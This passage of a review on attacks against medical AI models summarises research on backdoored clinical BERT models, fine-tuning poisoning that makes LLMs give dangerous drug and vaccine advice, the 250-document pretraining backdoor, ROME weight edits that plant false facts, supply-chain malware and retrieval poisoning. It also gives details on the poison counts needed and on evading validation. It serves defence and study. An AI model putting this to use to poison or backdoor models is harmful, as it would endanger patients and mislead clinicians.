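Lyu, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *BadCLM*, planted a backdoor in four versions of BERT that read intensive care notes and predict whether the patient will die in hospital. BERT is an older and smaller kind of language model that classifies text instead of writing it. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a public database of de-identified records from a US hospital, and covered 14,068 visits for training and 3,107 for testing. The trigger was a short string of letters inserted in a note.

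The models gave the attacker's answer in 88% to 91% of cases when the trigger was present. On clean notes, they had about the same AUC as untouched models, where AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor. ClinicalBERT's AUC, for example, was 0.79 with or without the backdoor.

The attack that makes dying patients look safe is more alarming, but the evidence for it is weaker. Of the 3,107 test patients, 2,748 survived, so a model that always predicted survival would be right 88.4% of the time. The backdoored model's clean accuracy was 89.5%, so it may have predicted survival for many dying patients even without the trigger, and Lyu and colleagues do not report how often it did. The reverse attack, which makes survivors look as if they will die, succeeded 90.3% of the time. This result is more convincing because the model's clean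 accuracy was 89.1%, which means it wrongly predicted death for at most about 12% of survivors when the trigger was absent.

Lyu and colleagues also changed the training procedure by adding a term to the loss that forced parts of the network to concentrate on the trigger. Someone who could only contribute notes could not do this, so the experiment is model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' sense.

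In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) attacked BioGPT, a small model that writes biomedical text. They attacked both the original model and a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write poisoned examples that answered questions about treatment and side effects but included an inappropriate term. The poisoned model then described mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, as a common treatment for diarrhoea.

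Das and colleagues call the planted terms "trigger words", but the terms appear in the model's answers, not in the questions, so this is untriggered poisoning by the definition above. On a test built from 44 expert-written questions and answers, the planted terms appeared much more often in the poisoned models' answers than in the clean models'. The poisoned models' answers also had lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. They scored 24.0 and 22.1, against 47.9 and 38.7 for the clean versions of BioGPT, so a reviewer looking for clumsy text would have suspected the clean models.

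### Fine-tuning against vaccines, safe prescribing and sensible testing

Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) ran a broader experiment in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They used GPT-4 to summarise 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III and set three tasks for each patient: decide whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, name a diagnosis and drugs, and list the tests needed. GPT-4 wrote a clean and a harmful answer for each task. The harmful answers argued against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), or ordered many needless scans. Each harmful answer included a medical justification.

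The team fine-tuned commercial and open models on data from 1,000 of these patients and tested them on data from the other 200. The table compares models trained on clean answers with models trained on harmful ones.

| Model | Vaccine recommended: clean / poisoned | Ibuprofen with warfarin: clean / poisoned | Ultrasound ordered: clean / poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% / 20.4% | 0.5% / 60.2% | 49.5% / 97.0% |
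| GPT-4 | 99.5% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 77.1% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% / 12.9% | 5.5% / 94.5% | 36.3% / 100% |
| Llama-2 70B | 86.6% / 2.5% | 1.0% / 80.6% | 22.4% / 81.6% |
| PMC-Llama 13B (medical) | 88.6% / 2.5% | 1.5% / 74.1% | 23.9% / 84.6% |

The clean fine-tuned models are a better baseline for the poisoned models than the originals are. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine to only 8.0% of patients, so comparing the poisoned model with the original would show little change. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's clean answers raised the rate to 86.6%.

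Llama-3.3 70B was more susceptible to poisoning than the older Llama-2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than its predecessor, GPT-4. The poisoned models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which were unlike the hospital notes they were trained on.

Yang and colleagues used fine-tuning prompts that contained no secret triggers, although their introduction describes them. The models learned to give bad answers to every patient. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can corrupt medical advice across many models, but it does not test how well a triggered version would work.

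#### How much poison it took

Yang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful answers in the fine-tuning data from none to all. Harmful behaviour increased with that share, levelling off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays but continuing to rise for vaccines and ultrasound. They conclude that the attack needs a substantial number of poisoned samples, and more for complex medical tasks than for the simpler tasks in earlier research.

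Because the training set stayed at 1,000 patients, the number of poisoned samples and their share increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which one matters. But the gradual rise is what one would expect without a trigger. If half the training answers recommend a vaccine and half advise against it, the model has no cue for which answer to give.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model and distributes the weights, so the attacker can poison every training example. Someone who only contributes examples to a hospital's own training set would have to supply a large part of it, so the need for so much poisoned data gives a hospital more protection when it trains the model itself.

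#### Benchmarks and weights

Yang and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4o on three medical benchmarks and described the effect of poisoning as absent or minor. That is true of most of the scores. The model poisoned to order needless tests scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on all three benchmarks. But the model poisoned to advise against vaccines fell from 73.6% to 69.9% on MedMCQA, and the one poisoned to prescribe the dangerous combination fell from 67.7% to 61.2% on PubMedQA. Both drops are more than three times the standard error of the difference, so they probably aren't due to chance. A hospital would struggle to detect poisoning from such drops, because it has no clean version of its model for comparison and a score of 69.9% looks unremarkable.

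The team also measured the largest absolute weight (L∞) in the adapters that fine-tuning added to Llama-3.3 70B, comparing models trained with 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned data. This value tended to rise with the proportion of poisoned data, particularly in one of the two matrices that make up each adapter. This is probably because the harmful answers were further from what the model would otherwise have said, so training had to change the weights more. Training on clean data for an unfamiliar task might have the same effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a given model's weights are unusually large.

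### The 250-document study

The best-known experiment on how many poisoned documents an attack needs is by Souly and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, attacking a larger model would take more poisoned documents, because larger models train on more text. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents could be enough regardless of model size.

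The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, except for some of the smaller models, which got half or double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

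Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. To test this, the team compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size learned the backdoor and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked almost as well on the largest model, even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

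#### Other behaviours needed other numbers

Gibberish is easy to teach, so the team also tried a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from saved copies. At poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, but the number was different. In runs where whole batches were poisoned, the backdoor became strong after four batches of 1,024 samples, or roughly 4,100 samples. Packing the poisoned samples so densely wastes some of them, so an attack that spread them out would need fewer. The number needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it stays about the same as the clean data grow, but 250 samples won't necessarily be enough for every behaviour.

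The team then turned to fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined success. They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, and reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at every size of training set. For that experiment they fitted the equation

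ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the total number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Setting ASR to 0.8 and solving for β gives about 32 samples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. The equation puts both figures lower than the experiment did, so it is a poor guide to the exact number, but it does show how little a hundredfold increase in clean data costs the attacker.

The training settings mattered more. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the weights, and lowering it by a factor of 16 increased the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. So an attacker who doesn't know the victim's settings can't know how many samples are needed.

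Two other papers suggest limits to the rule. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured general damage to a model's writing instead of a backdoor, and found that the damage grew roughly as a power law with the share of poisoned tokens. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that clean data can help the attacker. When 2% to 15% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, Qwen3-8B showed a planted persona 39% to 61% of the time. When 60% or more were poisoned, it did so at most 4.9% of the time. The effect appeared only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data almost eliminated it. The count or share of poisoned examples is therefore not enough to predict the result unless the content of the clean examples is also known.

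### From triggered gibberish to false beliefs

When an attack uses a trigger, the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training set. The previous section's formula, where q is the attacker's share of the text in a given context, suggests why. A nonsense trigger occurs only in the attacker's documents, so q is 1 in that context whether the rest of the training set holds a billion words or a trillion. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern.

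When an attacker plants a false claim about a common subject, the training data usually also contains many passages that contradict it. If 250 documents claim that a well-known vaccine causes infertility and 100,000 other passages say it doesn't, q is about 0.25%. If the developer then collects ten times as much text of the same sort, q falls to about 0.025%, and the attacker must write ten times as many documents to bring it back to 0.25%. The 250-document result is not evidence that a fixed number of documents would be enough in this case.

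The vaccine experiment by Alber and colleagues is consistent with this, since harmful output rose far less than the near-total change that a trigger can produce. But it differs from Souly and colleagues' experiment in too many other ways for a clean comparison.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) offers some evidence against the idea that abundant true text protects a belief. It continued training finished models on text that contained false facts. Beliefs changed abruptly rather than gradually, and common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what one would expect if abundant true text were protective. But the models had been trained on the true text earlier, and the new training set could be entirely false. That resembles a hospital adapting a finished model on a bad dataset more than it resembles false pages scattered through pretraining data.

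An attacker could avoid most of this competition by choosing an obscure subject. If the trigger were instead the patient's sex, 250 poisoned notes about women would compete with perhaps 5,000 clean notes about women in a fine-tuning set of 10,000. Narrowing the trigger to women over 80 who take a particular drug would leave few clean notes to contradict the poisoned ones, but the attack could then harm only a few patients.

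The behaviour being trained matters as well as the competition. A model can write gibberish just by abandoning what it has learned, but to recommend a wrong dose convincingly it must recognise the right patients, give a specific answer and justify it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, usually with success rates of 60% or more. They apply this conclusion to language models, image classifiers and scheduling agents.

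Their summary of the evidence labels each type of model with a clinical use it might have, such as "clinical decision support" or "medical imaging", but most of the experimental conditions it lists are not clinical. They include instruction tuning on standard language datasets, synthetic feedback, and CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs. Medical data appear only in the entry for image classifiers.

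The lower end of the range is also doubtful for pretraining. Abtahi and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues for "100-500", but poisoning with 100 documents failed in that study's pretraining runs. The entry for language models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters gives training sets of 1 million to 100 million tokens, but Souly and colleagues trained models of those same sizes on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

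Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why the number of poisoned samples needed is fixed. Developers often train on their data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples would produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total. Repetition may well help an attacker, but it can't fully explain the fixed number, because Souly and colleagues went through the data only once in their fine-tuning experiments.

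The medical experiments don't establish a fixed number of samples either. In Yang and colleagues' study, 500 poisoned samples would have been half the training set, and some harmful behaviours kept increasing beyond that point. It is fairer to say that a few hundred samples can be enough to teach a simple behaviour tied to a rare trigger, in the models tested so far. Abtahi and colleagues themselves caution that nobody has shown that the result extends from models with 13 billion parameters to those with more than 100 billion.

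### Does it follow that hospitals are exposed?

The case for exposure has four premises: a roughly fixed number of samples is enough, an insider or a web author can place that many, filtering and later training leave the effect intact, and validation misses it. A single attack has to satisfy all four, and none of these experiments demonstrates one that does. The gibberish backdoor needed few documents, but Souly and colleagues put them directly into the training data and state that they have not shown an attack that survives realistic later training. Yang and colleagues' models gave dangerous medical advice, but a few ordinary questions would have revealed this.

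#### Placing the samples

Publishing 250 web pages is easy. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues (2023) that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in a copy of Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set. Alber and colleagues saw less risk and classed Wikipedia as stable. Even if they are right, 250 documents are few enough for an attacker to place on other sites.

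An attacker who poisons web pages must also get the trigger into a hospital's input later. A nonsense string will not appear in a patient's chart unless someone puts it there. A real drug's name will appear in charts, but other web pages also mention the drug, so the attacker loses some of the advantage of a rare trigger.

An insider has better access to the chart but may have trouble getting enough samples into the training set. Das and colleagues used 65,000 notes from an archive that apparently held about 6.5 million, or 1%. If they had chosen at random, a clinician who wrote 250 poisoned notes could have expected two or three to be included. They instead chose notes about treatment and care planning, so a clinician who wrote mainly those could have expected more. Nurses and doctors also control only the note, whereas the attacks on instruction-following models used complete question-and-answer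 pairs. The people who write or export those pairs, including outside contractors, are better placed to carry out such attacks. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical it is to attack fine-tuning data than on how practical it is to attack the web.

#### Surviving filters and later training

A developer's filters would probably catch many documents that end in several hundred random tokens. Fluent poisoned text, such as the answers GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for Das and colleagues, would be much harder to remove. The gibberish experiment therefore shows how many poisoned documents must reach the model, and an attacker would have to publish more than that because filters would remove some.

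Results on whether further training on clean data removes a backdoor are mixed. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had arranged the poison. They tried too few arrangements to explain the pattern. When they poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning and then continued with clean data, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero, but only after about 100,000 clean examples. Das and colleagues fine-tuned on 65,000 notes and Yang and colleagues on 1,000 patients, so a hospital that adapts a backdoored model may well stop too early to remove the backdoor.

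Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Training the backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero. But the team knew that the problem was answering in German. A developer who doesn't know that a model recommends the wrong anticoagulant after a certain phrase has no reason to write corrective examples about anticoagulants.

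Souly and colleagues report that earlier studies disagree about whether backdoors persist through later training. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived, while those that make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. Perhaps this is because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests but doesn't train them against producing gibberish. If so, a backdoor that produces wrong but polite drug recommendations might also survive. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors lasted longer in larger models, which is a concern for hospitals, but they inserted the backdoors during fine-tuning instead of pretraining.

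#### Getting past validation

Validation on clean data is very unlikely to find a backdoor with a rare trigger. *BAPLe++* (2026) presents a backdoor for medical image models that is designed to pass standard validation, which the paper assumes uses only clean data. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia model scored within 0.6 percentage points of the clean model on seven of eight general benchmarks and one point lower on the eighth.

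A tester who guesses at triggers may miss a backdoor even when a guess is close. Souly and colleagues measured "near-trigger accuracy", the share of cases in which a model behaves normally when its input resembles the trigger. Poisoning lowered this accuracy at first, and similar phrases sometimes set off the backdoor, but further clean training quickly brought it back to almost 100%. An attack early in training may therefore be harder to find than a late one, because the model has time to learn the exact trigger.

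Using another model to review the answers may not help. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to distinguish clean answers from harmful ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would have been about 50% accurate on an equal mix, so GPT-4 was presumably shown harmful answers and accepted nearly all of them.

Untriggered attacks are much easier to catch if someone tests the model on the affected subject. A hospital that tested the poisoned GPT-4o on 20 patients from Yang and colleagues' test set could expect it to recommend the vaccine to about four of them. The clean model would recommend it to all or nearly all 20.

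## Compromised models, files and vendors

An attacker who can access the finished model doesn't need to poison its training data. They can change the weights directly or hide malicious code in the software around them. A hospital can also be at risk from the exact model its vendor meant to send, if the vendor unknowingly trained it on poisoned data.

Altered weights, malicious code and poisoned training data do different harm and leave different evidence. Altered weights make the model give wrong answers while the computer otherwise works normally, and the model file no longer matches the one the publisher released. Malicious code attacks the computer, so it can steal passwords or patient records while the model still answers correctly. A model trained on poisoned data arrives in an authentic file with no malicious code, so only its answers or the vendor's training records can reveal the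 problem.

### From the publisher to the hospital

Suppose a university publishes an open-weight medical model, whose weights anyone can download, and a hospital ends up using it inside a vendor's discharge assistant.

The university's own staff could alter the training data or the weights before release. Colleagues with access to the training records might notice, but outsiders are unlikely to. They can't check the weights by repeating the training, because randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce them exactly, as Huynh and Hardouin point out in *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 article from the company Mithril Security.

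The university uploads the weights to a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Anyone who steals the university's password or breaks into the site could replace the file. An attacker without that access can upload an altered copy under a similar name and hope that people download it by mistake. The university would notice a replaced file if it regularly compared the hosted copy with its own, but it might never come across a lookalike.

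Another group then publishes an adapter that improves the model's discharge summaries. The adapter could change the model's answers on any subject without altering the file that holds the original weights. Inspecting only that file would reveal nothing wrong, so a tester has to load the model and the adapter together.

Next, a volunteer makes a compressed copy that fits on cheaper hardware, usually by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes, and at 4 bits it takes up about 4. Rounding changes nearly every number, so a simple comparison with the original can't show whether the volunteer also changed something on purpose. Someone could repeat the compression with the same software and settings and compare the results, but people often download a ready-made copy to avoid that work.

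The vendor runs the model with software that loads the weights, breaks text into tokens and handles requests. This software relies on packages written by many other people, any of whom could add malicious code. The packages' maintainers, security firms and the vendor's engineers are the most likely to notice it, for example when a server starts sending data to an unfamiliar address.

The vendor adds its own instructions, filters and documents, and can replace the model in any update. If the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital has no file to inspect and depends on the vendor to announce changes. Clinicians may notice a strange answer, but each probably sees too few to recognise a pattern.

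A hospital can also become a supplier of models. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) describes groups that download a model from a central repository, fine-tune it locally and upload the result for others to use. A fault could spread from one hospital to the next this way.

### Planting a false fact in the weights

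In an early public demonstration, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face disabled the page after they publicly admitted what the model was. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, they had not told the site about the upload beforehand.

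The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was hard to detect, because nobody would expect an edit about the moon landing to affect a test of toxic language. One question about the moon landing would have revealed the edit. Mithril Security also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was developing a product to prove where models come from.

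#### Why editing differs from retraining

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts weights across much of the network, so it can easily affect what the model says about other subjects. Huynh and Hardouin instead used rank-one model editing (ROME), and Han and colleagues applied the same approach to medical facts. ROME relies on the finding that certain layers of a language model work somewhat like a lookup table.

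One of these layers multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents a subject such as insulin, by a matrix of weights W. The result, Wk, represents what the model associates with that subject, such as the treatment of high blood sugar. The attacker works out which result v* would lead the model to write a false answer, and adds a correction to the matrix:

W_new = W + (v* − Wk)bᵀ.

The attacker chooses the list b so that bᵀk = 1 for insulin and bᵀk′ is close to 0 for any other subject k′. For insulin, the new matrix gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, which is the false association. For a subject where bᵀk′ is 0.02, the result moves by only 2% of v* − Wk. Subjects closely related to insulin may have higher values, so any side effects are likely to appear there first.

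An attacker needs a copy of the weights and one false statement, but no training set. (The method still involves some optimisation, because the attacker finds v* with the same kind of calculation that training uses.)

Han and colleagues report that they manipulated 1.1% of the model's weights. This figure seems to be the edited matrix's share of the weights, since one such matrix in GPT-J holds about 67 million of the model's 6 billion. The edit itself is only two lists of numbers, about 20,000 in total, so an attacker could distribute it as an adapter of roughly 40 kilobytes and leave the original weights file untouched.

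#### The medical experiment

Han and colleagues tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements generated with GPT-4o. A doctor checked 50 test entries and judged 47 consistent with the intended falsehood. The team edited four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters each: GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron, a medical version of Llama-2.

After an edit, the model was less likely to complete a sentence correctly and much more likely to give the false answer, even when the team reworded the prompt. The team also edited GPT-J to associate nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, with treating high blood sugar. The model then confidently repeated the error in several other contexts.

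The edits did not change the models' perplexity, and Han and colleagues conclude that general performance was unaffected. But they appear to have made each edit separately, so this result applies to a model with one false fact rather than all 1,025. Perplexity is also a weak test, like a benchmark total, because a single false fact hardly affects it. Their measure of "locality" is more relevant because it tests whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same. Editing scored better on it than fine-tuning on the false statements.

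Han and colleagues call that fine-tuning a data poisoning attack, but it is model poisoning because they chose which layer to train. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which method would suit an attacker who already has the weights.

The team also tested the attack on questions from the US medical licensing exam. They wrote 1,048 false statements, each related to a question, and used them to edit Llama-3 8B. The edited model's answers differed from the original model's only 36.0% of the time, even though the attack targeted those questions, and some of the answers that changed may have been wrong to begin with. An edit that reliably changes how a model finishes a sentence may have much less effect on its answer to a clinical case that draws on several facts.

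Editing a model can also remove its safeguards. Han and colleagues changed one layer in the instruction-following version of Llama-3 and raised the success rate on a standard jailbreak benchmark from 2% to 58%. A prompt-based test would probably catch this kind of tampering.

It is less clear whether an edit survives further training. Han and colleagues say that an edit to a base model can carry over to the chat models that others build from it, which would make all of those models vulnerable. Their persistence test doesn't establish this, because they only checked whether the false fact was still present after some unrelated questions in the same conversation, and a model's weights don't change during a conversation. Testing the claim would require editing a base model, fine-tuning it on clean medical data, and then asking about the planted fact.

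Editing a model can also noticeably degrade its text. Das and colleagues, whose poisoned fine-tuning data the previous section described, used ROME to edit BioGPT, for example by replacing its link between pain and Tylenol with one between pain and mesna. The edited models' answers were less coherent and had higher perplexity than those of the models fine-tuned on poisoned examples, so a reviewer could have noticed something wrong without knowing which fact had changed.

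### Malicious code in model files and packages

Opening a model file can compromise a computer. Pickle, a common Python format for saving data, can store instructions as well as numbers, and Python runs those instructions when it loads the file. Synacktiv, a security firm, cites malicious models on Hugging Face that used a pickle file to give an outsider remote control of the computer.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Hospitals might well want such a tool to prepare clinical notes for research. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes an attack the following month that used a fake version, published under the name "Open-OSS" with a description copied almost word for word from the original. The fake version included a script that downloaded an infostealer,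 a program that collects saved passwords and other credentials, onto Windows computers.

heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* reports that the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, with over 240,000 downloads and 667 likes. These numbers are a poor measure of how many people it harmed, because most of the likes came from automated accounts and the first version of HiddenLayer's report called the download count "likely artificially inflated". Attackers can fake popularity, so a hospital shouldn't treat a high download count as a sign that a model is safe.

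Two months earlier, attackers had compromised a genuine package, LiteLLM, a widely used Python library that passes requests to models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions appeared on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, found that the malicious release stole credentials and spread to clusters of connected servers. One file in the release ran automatically, without a developer having to open anything.

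LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner they used in their release process. The attackers added the malicious code only to the packages on PyPI, not to the public source code on GitHub, according to the security firms quoted in VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* (2026). A hospital engineer who carefully read the code on GitHub would have missed it.

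Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs) were not affected. The image "pins" its packages, meaning it uses exact versions chosen in advance rather than the newest ones. Pinning protected these users because someone else discovered the problem before they updated. It would not have helped if the pinned version had been malicious.

Hugging Face suffered a breach in July 2026. The company stated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications it hosts for users), and that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The statement about the models is weaker than the one about the software. A hospital that had recorded a model's hash before July could have checked its copy without relying on either statement.

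None of these accounts describes a clinical model that gave staff or patients altered answers. The medical evidence comes from laboratory demonstrations by Han and colleagues and Das and colleagues. Cases in clinical use may have gone unreported, because a hospital that has no way to check its model for tampering would not know to report it.

### A genuine model trained on poisoned data

Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker poisons a medical foundation model (a large general model on which other products are built) at its vendor. They estimate that this could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once and take more than a year to detect. They suggest that the likely attacker is a foreign government, a dishonest employee or a competitor. They describe their scenarios as projections, not documented incidents, and rate their confidence in this one as medium.

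Part of their case rests on an analogy with SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and distributed it to customers as usual. The analogy supports the claim that one supplier can expose many organisations through an authentic update. It is less useful for understanding detection, because investigators can find malicious code by examining the software, whereas poisoned training data changes a model's numerical weights without adding any suspicious instructions.

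To detect the attack, Abtahi and colleagues propose running models from several vendors and investigating any that regularly disagrees with the others. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the proposal or assessed its cost. It would also fail if the vendors all built on the same poisoned model, since their products might then agree on the wrong answer. A hospital would need to know which base model each product uses before treating their agreement as reassuring.

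### What hashes, signatures, file formats and bills of materials prove

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from every byte of a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes of the releases it had checked so that users could compare their copies with them. Han and colleagues suggest checking medical models the same way, against the original hash from the official model hub.

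The comparison is only as trustworthy as the source of the original hash. An attacker who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the hash listed next to it. Hashes are also of little use for checking compressed copies, because a compressed copy's hash will differ from the original's whether or not someone has tampered with the copy.

A publisher's signature solves the problem of the replaced hash. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that file. An attacker who swaps the file can't produce a valid signature for the new one without the private key. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer is trustworthy. The owner of the "EleuterAI" account could have signed the edited model with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. If attackers take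 over a release process that signs packages automatically, their malicious versions will carry valid signatures too.

A safer file format stores only the weights and a description of their layout. It contains no instructions for the computer to carry out, which removes the danger of loading a malicious pickle file. Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation* reports that a Hugging Face spokesperson suggested safer formats, among other measures, after the PoisonGPT demonstration. Safer formats would not have stopped PoisonGPT, because its false fact was in the weights, or the fake Privacy Filter, because its malicious code was in a separate script that users had to run.

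A bill of materials lists a product's components, such as its base model, adapters, software packages and, ideally, training datasets. It records only what the supplier claims to have used. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem. A hospital whose vendors had supplied such lists in March could have searched them for the two malicious LiteLLM versions within minutes, instead of asking each vendor in turn.

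Suppose that a university publishes and signs a sound model, and an intruder at the hosting site later replaces it with a version that gives the wrong maximum dose of paracetamol. Now suppose instead that nobody touches the site, but the university releases an update that it has unknowingly trained on poisoned notes, with the same wrong dose. The checks perform very differently in the two cases:

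| Check | File swapped after publication | Authentic update trained on bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Detects the swap if the original hash comes from a source the intruder can't change | Finds nothing, because the file is the one the university released |
| Publisher's signature | Detects the swap, unless the intruder also has the private key | Finds nothing, because the university signed the update |
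| Safer file format | Finds nothing if the intruder changed only the weights | Finds nothing, because the file contains no malicious code |
| Bill of materials | Finds nothing unless it includes a hash or signature to check | Finds nothing at first, but helps to identify affected products once someone knows which dataset is bad |

Even when a file has been swapped, the signature helps only if someone checks it before using the file. If the vendor builds the altered model into the discharge assistant without checking the model's signature, then signs the finished product, the hospital will see a valid signature from its vendor. Each organisation in the chain therefore has to verify what it receives before it signs what it passes on.

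Huynh and Hardouin proposed establishing a model's origin with a cryptographic proof that ties its weights to a specific dataset and training program. If it worked, the proof would reveal edits made to the weights after training but not poisoning of the dataset, so the bad update would pass this check as well.

Han and colleagues propose a permanent record of every change to a model, plus automated medical tests and clinician review before anyone accepts an update. The record could help a hospital find and restore an earlier version, but only the tests and the review could detect the wrong dose in the authentic update, and only if someone asked the model about paracetamol. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has extensively validated hashes or permanent records for this purpose in large-scale use.

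## Poisoned documents and agent memory

A sound model with a valid signature can still give wrong advice if its input contains false or misleading text. An attacker might put a false dose in the hospital's policy library, for example, or plant a misleading record in an agent's memory. Neither attack changes the weights the publisher released. The wrong advice appears only when the software includes the planted text in the model's input, and it stops when someone deletes the text.

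*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) likewise distinguishes poisoning of memory and retrieval during use from poisoning during training. A hospital can remove a false passage from its library in an afternoon, which is much easier than removing a false claim from a model's weights.

Deleting the poisoned text can therefore help locate the falsehood as well as remove it. If a new conversation produces the same error after the deletion, the falsehood is probably in the weights or in a copy that nobody has found. Hospitals have many such copies, because search software may keep its own index of the documents and clinicians paste old notes into new ones. Deletion can't reverse a prescription that a doctor has already signed.

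### Why one passage can matter in a large library

Many retrieval systems compare meanings instead of matching words. The software converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the user's question in the same way and scores each passage d against the question q, often by cosine similarity:

s(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖),

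where E(q) and E(d) are the two embeddings. The score is highest, at 1, when the embeddings point in the same direction. The software then gives the model a fixed number of the highest-scoring passages, and the rest have no effect on the answer.

Suppose a hospital's library has 50,000 passages, six of them about reversing warfarin, and the software retrieves the four highest-scoring passages for each question. An attacker adds one passage with the wrong dose. When a doctor asks about reversing warfarin before surgery, the four best genuine passages score 0.84, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.76, and the planted one scores 0.82. It ranks second and displaces the fourth genuine passage. The planted passage is 0.002% of the library but a quarter of the passages given to the model. The 49,994 passages on other subjects give no protection because they would not be retrieved for this question.

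The retrieval score measures whether a passage is on the right subject, so a passage with the wrong dose scores about as well as one with the correct dose. An attacker may even have an advantage over guideline writers, because the attacker can write for one expected question while they have to cover a whole subject.

A planted passage can be retrieved and still fail, because the model may detect that it contradicts the other three passages. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists a 90% success rate for a retrieval-poisoning attack by Zou and colleagues (2024). In a hospital, the rate would also depend on who can add documents and whether the software favours approved sources.

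### One false recommendation in a discharge note

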